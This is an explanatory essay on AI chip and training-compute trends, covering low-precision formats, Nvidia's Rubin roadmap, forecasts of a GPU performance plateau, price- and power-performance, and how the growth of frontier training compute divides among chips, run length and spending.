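In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in four-bit precision (FP4). It scored 62.6% on a difficult test of general knowledge, the same as a version trained in FP8. But they kept some layers in 16 bits, and each block of 16 numbers shared an 8-bit scaling factor, which added half a bit per number. The result is encouraging for FP4, though a 12-billion-parameter model is small by current standards.

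*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) suggests why going much lower would be difficult. The researchers trained hundreds of small models at different precisions and found that using fewer bits has about the same effect as removing parameters. In their formula, a model with *N* parameters stored in *P* bits performs like one with

*N*_eff = *N*(1 − e^(−*P*/*γ*))

parameters, where *γ* is a constant fitted to the data. Similar penalties apply to the other numbers in the calculation, and they multiply. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that *γ* is 3 for each of three such penalties. The model would then keep 81% of its effective size at 8 bits, 40% at 4 bits and 12% at 2 bits. Going from 4 bits to 2 would double the speed but lose more than two-thirds of the effective size.

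Kumar and colleagues estimated that 7 or 8 bits gives the best result for a given amount of computing, and expected training formats not to shrink below 4 bits. Their largest models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and Nvidia's later result suggests that careful scaling makes 4 bits more usable than their formula implies. Even so, a forecaster can reasonably count on only one more doubling from smaller number formats in training, from FP8 to FP4, and should be very sceptical of any forecast that needs two.

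### The largest chip a factory can print

Chipmakers can also add transistors by making the chip bigger, but GPUs have nearly reached the size limit for a single piece of silicon, or die. Factories print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a disc of silicon, one die at a time. Current equipment can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, at once, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quad-Die-Package*.

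This limit is why the B200 consists of two dies. Earlier Nvidia products such as the K80 also had several GPU dies on one board, but the connection between them was relatively slow. Using several dies can also save money, because a defect ruins less silicon.

The P100 had one die with 15.3 billion transistors, while each Blackwell die has 104 billion and each Rubin die 168 billion. Counted per die, transistors doubled every 2.9 years rather than every 2.1.

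Speed per die has grown more slowly still in recent years. The H100, a single die, reached 990 TFLOPS in dense FP16 in 2022. Each of the B200's two dies reaches 1,100 to 1,250 TFLOPS, so most of the gain from the H100 to the B200 came from adding the second die. Rubin reaches 2,000 TFLOPS per die, about twice the H100's speed after nearly four years. A Rubin package has two dies and is four times as fast as the H100, a doubling about every two years. GPU speed in FP16 has grown at about the pace of Moore's law since 2022, but one of the two doublings came from the extra die.

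### Four dies in one package

Nvidia planned to double the number of dies again in 2027 with Rubin Ultra. The original design put four dies and 16 stacks of memory in one package, with up to 100,000 TFLOPS in FP4, according to Blogspan's *Nvidia Rubin Ultra*.

Such a large package is hard to hold together. The dies sit side by side on a carrier containing the fine wiring that connects them. Larger carriers tend to warp more during manufacture, and a distortion of a few micrometres can break a connection. *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相* (Ohara, 2026) reports that the first prototype failed in early 2026 because the carrier had bent in several directions, pulling wiring away from the dies. A second prototype reportedly failed too.

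In June 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version of Rubin Ultra over "manufacturing execution concerns". Rubin Ultra was also missing from the roadmap Nvidia showed that month. Nvidia said in July that its roadmap was intact, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) notes that the company did not address rumours of a delay to the next rack design. The details of the failure come from unnamed sources, so they are less certain than the change in the roadmap.

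Nvidia still seems to be pursuing larger packages. In November 2026 it announced Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific simulation due in 2028, with more than 50,000 ordinary cores. Rubin has 28,672 on two dies, so the new chip would need at least three and a half Rubin dies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) suggests that the chip may use a four-die layout like the one planned for Rubin Ultra.

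### Nvidia's roadmap in comparable figures

The next table gives dense speeds in TFLOPS, per package and then per die. The figures for both versions of Rubin Ultra are estimates that assume its dies would be as fast as Rubin's.

| Chip | Status in late 2026 | Dies | Dense FP4 | Dense FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | On sale since 2024 | 2 | 10,000 (5,000 per die) | 2,200–2,500 (1,100–1,250) |
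| B300 | On sale since 2025 | 2 | 14,000 (7,000) | about 2,500 (1,250) |
| Rubin | Shipping since August 2026 | 2 | 35,000 (17,500) | 4,000 (2,000) |
| Rubin Ultra, original design | Planned for 2027, reportedly cancelled | 4 | about 70,000 (17,500) | about 8,000 (2,000) |
| Rubin Ultra, reported replacement | Planned for 2027 | 2 | about 35,000 (17,500) | about 4,000 (2,000) |
| Feynman | Planned for 2028 | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

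Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin is higher, at 50,000 TFLOPS for FP4 inference. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes this as five times Blackwell's speed, but that compares Rubin's inference figure with the B200's dense figure of 10,000. Rubin's dense figure is 3.5 times the B200's. The gain over the B300, the chip that Rubin directly replaces, is 2.5 times in FP4 and about 1.6 times in FP16.

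Rubin is the newest Nvidia generation that customers can use. Paid shipments of complete racks began in August 2026, and Microsoft was the first to put them to work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports sales of nearly $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October, with racks running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Tom's Hardware had earlier calculated from estimated prices that sales on this scale would mean roughly 180,000 to 290,000 GPUs if Nvidia sold only complete racks.

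Feynman is much less certain. TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* (2026) says it will use a new kind of memory and 3D stacking, which places layers of circuitry on top of each other. Any speed a forecast gives for Feynman is therefore a guess.

### A predicted plateau

Packaging can't help indefinitely if transistors stop shrinking. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) forecasts that GPUs will plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 TFLOPS in FP32, excluding tensor cores.

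Epoch AI first fitted a formula to 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021:

log₁₀(speed in FLOP/s) = 10.067 + 0.919 log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 log₁₀(process size in nanometres)

These two features account for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of speed. Epoch AI then extended the trends in both until they reached a physical limit. It assumed that process size would stop shrinking somewhere between about 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The lower figure is close to the width of a silicon atom. After that, designers could fit more cores into the same number of transistors only by making each core simpler. The simplest cores in the data had 600,000 transistors each, and the simplest on chips used for machine learning had about 2.4 million.

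Both limits are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values. In the median run, transistors stopped shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stopped growing in 2033. Epoch AI also cites conflicting forecasts from a 2022 industry roadmap, which expected shrinking to level off around 2028, and an analyst, who thought transistor density could still increase 20 to 100 times.

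Rubin provides a simple test of the formula. It has 28,672 cores and is made on a 3-nanometre process, so the formula predicts about 94 TFLOPS, while Nvidia lists 130. The formula also underestimates the B300, predicting about 62 when the real figure is about 75. It leaves out clock speed, which probably explains much of the error for Rubin. Each core does two operations per clock cycle, so the listed speeds imply about 1.8 GHz for the B300 and 2.3 GHz for Rubin.

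All of this is consistent with the plateau. Rubin has just entered the predicted range and is about three doublings below the top. Epoch AI found that the fastest GPUs doubled in speed every 2.7 years. At that rate, they would reach the top of the range in about 2034.

The model's simpler cores look less realistic. Rubin has nearly 12 million transistors per ordinary core, up from about 10 million in the B300, because so much of the chip now consists of tensor cores and other circuits. Nvidia is not moving towards the large numbers of very simple cores that the model has in its final years.

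The plateau is also not a limit on AI performance, since Rubin already reaches 4,000 TFLOPS in FP16 on its tensor cores, four times the highest figure in the predicted range. But tensor cores are made of transistors too. If transistors do stop shrinking around 2030, AI chips will lose their most regular source of growth so far, and all further gains will have to come from new designs or more silicon.

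Epoch AI lists several assumptions that could make the forecast wrong. It assumed that transistors would keep shrinking at the pace of the previous 15 years, although rising research costs could slow them down. It did not model heat separately, and it ignored 3D chips, which could push the plateau higher. It also relied on process labels, but a process called 3 nanometres has considerably larger features, so transistors may not reach their atomic size limit when the label reaches 0.7. Epoch AI defends using the labels on the grounds that they have closely tracked the real dimensions of transistors in the past.

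### Why growth could continue anyway

A 2023 article in Asterisk argued that progress could continue after transistors reach their minimum size. It estimated that stacking and other new designs could make transistors at least ten times as dense by 2030, perhaps with another tenfold gain in the following decade. Chips designed for a single purpose might add as much as another factor of ten.

Stacking is the more important possibility, because in principle a chipmaker can keep adding layers. But the estimate for 2030 now looks too optimistic for GPUs. Nvidia's first GPU generation with advanced 3D stacking isn't due until 2028, and moving from Blackwell to Rubin multiplied the transistor count by only 1.6. Heat is the main obstacle. Two layers of working transistors produce about twice as much heat in the same area, and the lower layer is harder to cool. Asterisk noted that heat might prevent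 memory makers from stacking more than 12 layers, and processors run hotter than memory.

Rubin's dense FP8 speed per transistor is about twice the B200's, which is good evidence that designers can still find large improvements through specialisation, without smaller transistors. This is more than one might expect, because GPUs had already taken over the main advantage of single-purpose chips when they gained tensor cores. However, the improvement came from favouring FP8 and FP4 over FP16, and only a limited part of the chip is left to convert.

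Replacing transistors is far more speculative. Asterisk put the possible gain at 5 to 1,000 times. Switches that use light can be extremely fast, but their light channels must be hundreds of nanometres wide, so far fewer switches fit on a chip. Memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, might become smaller than transistors but remain unproven. A forecast to 2030 can safely leave out both technologies.

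Connecting more packages is the easiest gain to repeat. Dally pointed out that fast links between GPUs add to the gains from each chip, and Nvidia is now joining eight racks of 72 Rubin GPUs into a system of 576. Ohara thinks this was a stopgap for the trouble with Rubin Ultra. The larger system's extra speed comes from buying more chips, so a forecaster who counts it as chip improvement and also assumes a growing number of chips counts the same gain twice.

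### A worked example: from Rubin to 2030

Suppose Nvidia adopts a new manufacturing process every two years, and each one multiplies the number of transistors per die by 1.6, as the last one did. Suppose also that speed per transistor stays the same within each number format. Two new processes would then make a 2030 chip about 2.6 times as fast as Rubin (1.6 × 1.6). Doubling the number of dies would double that speed, and so would training in FP4 instead of FP8.

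| Assumption for 2030 | Speed compared with Rubin | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two new manufacturing processes | 2.6 times | 26% |
| Also four dies per package instead of two | 5.1 times | 50% |
| Also training in FP4 instead of FP8 | 10.2 times | 79% |

If the long-run FP16 trend of 62.3% a year continued, performance would grow by a factor of 6.9. Better manufacturing and a four-die package would not be enough to reach that. With FP4 training as well, the gain would exceed it, but continuing the trend to 2035 would then require another change of the same size, such as eight dies per package or 2-bit training.

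Even the 26% may be too high if the time between new manufacturing processes keeps growing. New designs could raise it, as they did for Rubin in FP8. The four-die package contains twice as much silicon, so it would cost more and draw more power. A developer on a fixed budget would therefore gain much less from it than the table suggests.

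## Growth per dollar and per watt

For a developer with a fixed budget, price-performance, the computing speed bought per dollar of chip price, matters more than speed per chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives release prices of $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 and $34,000 for the H100 in 2022. A budget of $10 million would have bought about 1,750 P100s, with a combined dense FP16 speed of about 33,000 TFLOPS, or about 290 H100s, with a combined speed of about 290,000 TFLOPS. The H100 was 52 times as fast as the P100, but the buyer got only about nine times the speed for the same money.

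A ninefold gain in performance per dollar in a little over six years is a doubling about every two years. Epoch AI puts the gain at 17 times, which implies a chip about 100 times as fast. That is roughly the ratio of the H100's FP8 speed to the P100's FP16 speed, so the change in number format probably accounts for about half of the 17-fold gain.

Price-performance is also the closer comparison with Moore's law. Moore's original forecast was about cost, and in the law's best decades CPUs improved without large increases in price or power. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that as GPUs have become faster, they have generally also become more expensive and used more energy. They estimate that a B300 costs almost five times as much as a top Intel or AMD processor of the same year and draws 2.2 to 3.1 times the power.

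### Price-performance since 2007

Launch prices of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs rose by 14.8% a year from 2007 to 2025, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Dividing the growth in FP16 speed by the growth in price gives 1.623 / 1.148 = 1.414, or about 41% a year. Their direct fit to speed per dollar gives 40.8%, and the doubling time is

ln 2 / ln 1.408 = 2.03 years

GPU speed per dollar is growing only about as fast as Moore's law. In ten years at the measured rates, speed per chip would grow 127-fold but speed per dollar only 31-fold, compared with 32-fold for a doubling every two years.

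| | All datacentre GPUs | Best chip of each year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed per chip | 62.3% a year | 68.7% a year |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 22.7% |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 40.8% | about 37.5% |
| Doubling time of speed per dollar | 2.0 years | 2.2 years |

The best chips improved faster than the rest, but their prices also rose faster, so their performance per dollar grew slightly more slowly. Growth per dollar also varied by measure. It was 31.3% a year for FP32 speed and 49.7% for sparse FP16 speed, which helps only buyers whose models can use sparsity. Memory capacity per dollar grew only 9% a year, doubling every eight years.

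The price data are weaker than the speed data. Nvidia rarely publishes a price for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own prices, so Del Sozzo and colleagues found usable prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs. Their price trend explains just over half of the variation in the logarithm of price. The fit for speed per dollar is much tighter, with an R² of 0.90. A rough 90% interval for its growth rate, calculated from that R², is 38% to 44% a year, which includes the 41% a year implied by Moore's law.

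Earlier work found slower growth. In 2022, Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, including many gaming cards, and found that FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or 33% a year. For 26 models that researchers had used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years (95% interval: 1.54 to 3.13 years). Epoch AI suspected that part of this faster growth came from laboratories choosing better GPUs over time, and recommended about 2.5 years as more reliable. For the GPUs with the most speed per dollar in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years.

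In that study, speed per chip doubled every 2.31 years, only slightly faster than speed per dollar. The gap between the two is large for expensive datacentre chips with tensor cores, which became standard for language models. Epoch AI later estimated that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, still slower than Moore's law.

### What buyers actually bought

Epoch AI's newer estimate weights 24 chips by sales, so models that few customers bought count for little. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides it by the total spent on them:

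performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units) / Σ(price × units)

From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, inflation-adjusted performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%). That is a doubling every 1.7 years, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives the same figure. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust for inflation, so their 40.8% should be compared with Epoch AI's unadjusted estimate of 45%.

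Performance here means a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, a formula taken from US export rules. An H100 does 990 trillion operations a second in FP16 and twice as many in FP8. Multiplying the speed in trillions by the number of bits gives 15,840 for both formats, so using the smaller one doesn't raise the chip's score. This removes the largest source of exaggeration in Nvidia's own comparisons.

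But the correction fails when halving the bits more than doubles the speed, because the formula uses whichever format gives the highest result. This happens with the GB300, a B300 sold in a system with Nvidia's own CPUs. Epoch AI calculates that it costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 after inflation and has roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. The factor of 200 matches the GB300's FP4 speed of about 15,000 TFLOPS, which gives 60,000 when multiplied by 4 bits. Its FP16 speed of 2,500 TFLOPS, multiplied by 16 bits, gives only 40,000. In FP16, the GB300 is about 132 times as fast as the P100. Its speed per dollar is about 24 times as high, which is again a doubling about every two years.

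The GB300 strongly affects the recent trend because it accounted for more than half of all spending at the end of 2025. Counting it at its FP16 speed lowers its performance by a third, and the same fit to Epoch AI's quarterly figures then gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%. The higher figure applies to developers who can use FP4, but about 40% is the safer assumption for training in larger formats.

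The growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still choosing the H100, and then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. By the last quarter of 2025, the GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79% of spending, so most of that switch was over. Anyone who projects the faster rate forward is assuming that buyers can make a similar switch every year.

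Some of the change came from shifts in the mix of chips sold rather than from better technology. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export rules for China, gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. In early 2025 it accounted for about a tenth of spending, which lowered the overall average by about 9%. Its sales collapsed after a ban that April, and the average rose as a result.

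### Speed per watt

Power per chip has risen too, though more slowly than price. Del Sozzo and colleagues measure this by thermal design power, the heat that a chip's cooling system has to handle, which is often about two-thirds of the maximum draw. The best chip's rating rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. The fitted trend for the best chips is growth of 8.6% a year. For all datacentre GPUs it is only 4.6%, largely because cards that fit a standard server slot can draw at most about 300 watts.

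Since power rose much more slowly than speed, FP16 speed per watt grew by about 55% a year, doubling every 1.6 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found slower growth, with a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's newer overview of AI chips also gives 40% a year, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40% a year means doubling in 2.1 years, and doubling in 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year.

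The slower rate fits recent chips better. By Epoch AI's figures, the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of roughly 30% a year. As with speed per chip, the long-run trend includes the one-time gain from tensor cores.

Speed per watt limits how much computing a site with a fixed electricity supply can do. Suppose a datacentre has 100 megawatts and its GPUs receive 40% of that, the typical share according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest goes to other equipment and cooling. The site could run about 57,000 H100s at 700 watts each or 40,000 B200s at about 1,000 watts each.

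| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed per chip | 990 TFLOPS | 2,200 TFLOPS |
| Power per chip | 700 watts | 1,000 watts |
| Chips on the site | 57,000 | 40,000 |
| Total speed | 56 million TFLOPS | 88 million TFLOPS |

Each B200 is 2.2 times as fast as an H100, but replacing every chip would make the site only about 1.6 times as fast. A developer who could afford more chips would need more electricity to run them.

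Electricity is a much smaller cost. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 1,000-watt chip for a year costs about $700, or $1,750 including its share of the site's other power use. Over four years that comes to $7,000, about a fifth of the price of a B200. Four years is a reasonable estimate of a chip's working life, because Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

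Whether power or money runs out first depends partly on how many watts a dollar of chips needs. Epoch AI says this ratio has stayed roughly flat, because speed per watt and speed per dollar improved at similar rates. The MIT growth rates imply that it has fallen by about 9% a year since 2007. For recent chips it looks closer to flat, since an H100 at its 2025 price needs about 27 watts per $1,000 and a B200 needs 25 to 33. If the ratio stays flat, a developer who doubles spending on chips will need about twice the power. However, Epoch AI has also published an argument that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think.

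### Which price to use

Prices for the same GPU can differ by a factor of two or more. The table gives examples that Epoch AI collected or estimated for its record of chip sales.

| GPU | Chip alone | Per GPU in a complete system |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | about $10,000 in 2023 | $25,000, list price in 2020 |
| H100 | $20,000–23,000 in late 2024 | about $35,000 |
| B200 | $30,000–40,000 | $44,000–49,000 in a 72-GPU rack |
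| B300 | $38,000–49,000 | $51,000–55,000 in a 72-GPU rack |

Customers can pay more or less than a GPU's list price. The H100's release price was $34,000, but Huang has said that Nvidia sold 4 million GPUs of that generation for $100 billion, an average of $25,000. During shortages, resellers charge more than usual. One article found street prices in China of $35,000 to $69,000 for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, though Epoch AI considers the top of that range unrepresentative.

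A complete system also includes CPUs, networking and other parts, which add roughly 40% to the price of the GPUs in an eight-GPU H100 server. If this percentage stays constant, a budget buys less computing, but the growth rate of speed per dollar doesn't change. Comparing the price of a GPU alone with the price of a complete system can distort that rate. From the A100 to the GB200, FP16 speed rose about eightfold in four years. Using system prices for both, speed per dollar rose by a factor of 4.3, or 44% a year. Using the price of an A100 alone and a GB200 in a rack, it rose by a factor of only 1.7, or 15% a year.

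Comparing the prices of the chips alone gives growth of 23% a year, but this doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the A100's $10,000 price is from three years after its release, while the B200's is from its launch. A fair comparison would use prices from the same point in each chip's life.

Profit margins cause another mismatch. The B200 costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, so about 80% of its selling price is gross margin. That estimate excludes research, software and networking costs, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia probably earns a lower margin on the complete systems that bring in most of its Blackwell revenue.

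Google designs its own chips and buys them through Broadcom, so it pays the production cost plus Broadcom's margin. At that price, its TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while the GB300 gives 2.3 times as much, according to Epoch AI's figures. But a B200 priced at its production cost would give about nine times as much as the H100. So Google's advantage comes largely from avoiding Nvidia's margin, and a developer who rents TPUs from Google probably won't get all of it.

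A change in margins can also look like technical progress. At an 80% margin, a chip that costs $6,400 to make sells for $32,000. If competition reduced the margin to 60%, the price would fall to $16,000 and price-performance would double. That doubling usually takes about two years, but the gain from this margin cut would happen only once.

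## From chips to training compute

A developer that knows the price and speed of a chip can work out how much computing speed its budget will buy. To turn that speed into training compute, the total number of operations in a training run, it also has to know how long the run will last and what share of peak speed the chips will achieve:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

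For example, 100 H100s running at 40% of their 990 TFLOPS for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, would do 100 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²³ FLOP.

### What limits each term

Training compute depends partly on the number of chips, which money, electricity and supply limit, and on each chip's peak speed. The peak speed used in a calculation has to match the run's number format. An analyst who applies an H100's FP16 peak to an FP8 run will calculate twice the real utilisation. The same mismatch can distort comparisons of clusters. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, puts the peak speed of a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 31.5 times that of the roughly 20,000 A100s it says OpenAI used for GPT-4, but this compares FP8 on the H100s with 16-bit arithmetic on the A100s. With 16-bit arithmetic on both, the ratio is about 16.

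Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Much of the shortfall comes from communication. The chips divide the text and the model between them, and after each step they have to combine their corrections to the parameters before any can continue. A slow link or chip therefore delays the rest. Adding chips tends to increase the shortfall, because each one has less arithmetic to do between exchanges.

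Developers control training time most directly, but a long run ties them to ageing technology. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date and chooses its hardware and training methods when the run begins. If it starts *T* years before the deadline, it gets *T* years of computing with technology e^(−*rT*) times as good as what will be available at the deadline, where *r* is the exponential rate of improvement per year. The product *T*e^(−*rT*) is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI estimates that hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and training methods by a factor of 3, so *r* = ln(1.35 × 3), or about 1.4. The longest worthwhile run is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

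That matches Epoch AI's own median, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and at that rate would reach the limit in about 2027. The limit is soft because a developer can probably add new chips partway through a run.

### Failures in long runs

Large clusters also lose time to breakdowns. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* calculates from this a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one every 30 minutes.

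Because the chips work in step, a single failure can stop the whole run. Engineers therefore save the state of the training at intervals and restart from the last save. Frequent saving wastes time, but infrequent saving means repeating more work after a failure. If each save takes time *c*, the interval between saves is *t*, and each of *g* chips fails at rate *λ*, the share of time lost is

*L* = *c*/*t* + *gλt*/2

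The second term assumes that a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when *t* = √(2*c*/(*gλ*)), where it equals √(2*cgλ*). For the Llama run, if each save takes 2.5 seconds, the best interval is about four minutes and the loss is about 2.1%. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with equally fast saves would lose about 5.3%, because the loss grows only with the square root of the number of chips.

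This formula leaves out restart time. Epoch AI roughly estimates five minutes per failure for the Llama run, so with a failure every 30 minutes, restarts would take up another sixth of the run. Developers can shorten the delay by keeping copies of the training state in other GPUs' memory and having spare machines ready. Google has described doing something similar for its Gemini models. Epoch AI concludes that failures won't cap the size of training runs. That seems right in principle, but the engineering is hard. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* said fault tolerance was what they would need most for another tenfold increase.

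### Three runs worked through

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is the best documented of the three. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, list 10,000 V100s running at an average of 24.6 TFLOPS for 14.8 days:

10,000 × 24.6 × 10¹² × 14.8 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI measured both the average speed and the total. The V100's peak is 125 TFLOPS, so utilisation was only 20%.

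Google used its chips much more efficiently to train LaMDA, a conversational model. According to *LaMDA* (2022), 1,024 TPU v3 chips ran for 57.7 days at 56.5% of their 123 TFLOPS peak, which comes to 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP. The two kinds of chip had almost the same peak speed, but Google did 13% more computation than OpenAI with 40% as many chip-days.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, its 2023 model. SemiAnalysis estimates it at 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from about 20,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's peak of 310 TFLOPS, that implies a utilisation of about 42%, well within the normal range. Epoch AI's estimate is almost the same, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it also relies on secondhand reports of the hardware, so it only weakly confirms the first. Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of its "Speculative" grade, which means the true value could be up to 31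 times higher or lower. That seems too cautious, because if the reported chips and dates are right, any utilisation from 30% to 50% gives between 1.4 and 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The largest run with a published estimate is probably Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs forecasting questions, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and calls it the largest model to date. Epoch AI separately estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours. At full FP16 speed, that many hours would give

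246 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 990 × 10¹² ≈ 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

so the two estimates together imply a utilisation of 57%, above the normal range. xAI may have done some of the training in FP8, or the estimates may simply not fit together. At 40% utilisation, the same chip-hours would give 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI warns that both figures rest largely on vague public statements by xAI.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
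|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 V100s | about 20,000 A100s (reported) | H100s, number uncertain |
| Peak 16-bit speed per chip | 125 TFLOPS | 310 TFLOPS | 990 TFLOPS |
| Training time | 14.8 days | 90–100 days (reported) | 246 million chip-hours in all (estimated) |
| Utilisation | 20% (measured) | about 42% (implied) | about 57% (implied) |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (disclosed) | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (estimated) | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (estimated) |

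Training compute is even harder to estimate for other recent models. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's early 2025 model, Epoch AI lists 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure it apparently inferred from the model's test scores. On models with known training compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Using evidence about the cluster, Epoch AI has also estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that would be 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or two to nine times the listed figure. When a developer publishes the sizes of its model and training data, analysts can instead calculate the number of operations from those. Epoch AI prefers this method because it doesn't require guessing the utilisation.

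### Dividing the growth among the terms

Training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. Little information about the largest closed models has come out since early 2025, so the trend mainly describes the years before that.

To find out how much of this growth came from faster chips, we can take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

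ln(compute growth) = ln(growth in chips) + ln(growth in peak speed) + ln(growth in utilisation) + ln(growth in training time)

The left side is ln 5 = 1.609. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed per GPU grew 62.3% a year, and ln 1.623 = 0.484. Faster GPUs therefore account for 0.484 / 1.609, or 30%, of the growth. The calculation uses logarithms because growth factors multiply. Dividing the percentage increases instead (62 / 400, since fivefold growth is a 400% increase) would treat the growth as additive and give GPUs a share of only 16%.

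Training time grows by a factor of 1.4 a year and accounts for another 21% of the growth in training compute. The remaining half must come from using more chips and, to a lesser extent, using them better. Together, these two changes have to multiply training compute by 5 / (1.623 × 1.4) = 2.2 each year.

Epoch AI measured the terms directly for models that were among the ten largest of their time, starting in 2018:

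| Term | Growth per year, from the 5-fold trend | Share | Growth per year, as measured by Epoch AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 1.62 times | 30% | 1.41 times | 27% |
| Training time | 1.4 times | 21% | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Number of chips | 2.2 times, with utilisation | 49% | 1.69 times | 41% |

Chip speed accounts for a little under a third of the growth in training compute under both methods, but the share from longer runs differs. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but left it out of the shares because it had figures for only 22 models. Utilisation can't contribute for long anyway, since a developer already at 40% could gain at most a factor of 2.5.

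Epoch AI's estimate of growth in chip speed depends on the starting year. It rises from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year if the data begin in 2017, when tensor cores arrived. From the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, speed per chip grew more slowly, by about 37% a year. If that pace continued, chip speed would account for only a fifth, on a log scale, of a fivefold yearly increase in training compute.

Comparing GPT-3 with Grok 4 gives a rough check. Training compute rose about 1,600-fold from one to the other, or a little over 4-fold a year. Peak chip speed rose 7.9-fold, utilisation 2.9-fold and chip-days about 69-fold. On a log scale, peak chip speed accounted for 28% of the increase, utilisation for 14% and chip-days for 57%.

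### The contribution of spending

Even 30% overstates what better chips contribute per dollar, because faster GPUs also cost more. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grew 3.5 times a year. With training compute growing 5 times a year, higher spending accounts for about 78% of that growth on a log scale (ln 3.5 / ln 5).

The rest came from more computation per dollar, which grew by a factor of 5 / 3.5 = 1.43 a year. That is close to the 40.8% annual growth in FP16 speed per dollar in the previous section, but the two need not match, because utilisation affects only computation per dollar.

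The spending figure is uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that training costs grew 2.4 times a year, with an interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At 2.4 times a year, spending would still account for more than half of the 5-fold annual growth (ln 2.4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.54). Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending and a smaller part to hardware. A forecast that extends the 5-fold trend therefore depends mostly on budgets continuing to grow.

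### How clusters have grown

Pilz and colleagues compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they started up.

| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Total 16-bit speed | 2.5 times |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 times |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 times |
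| Power | 2.0 times |

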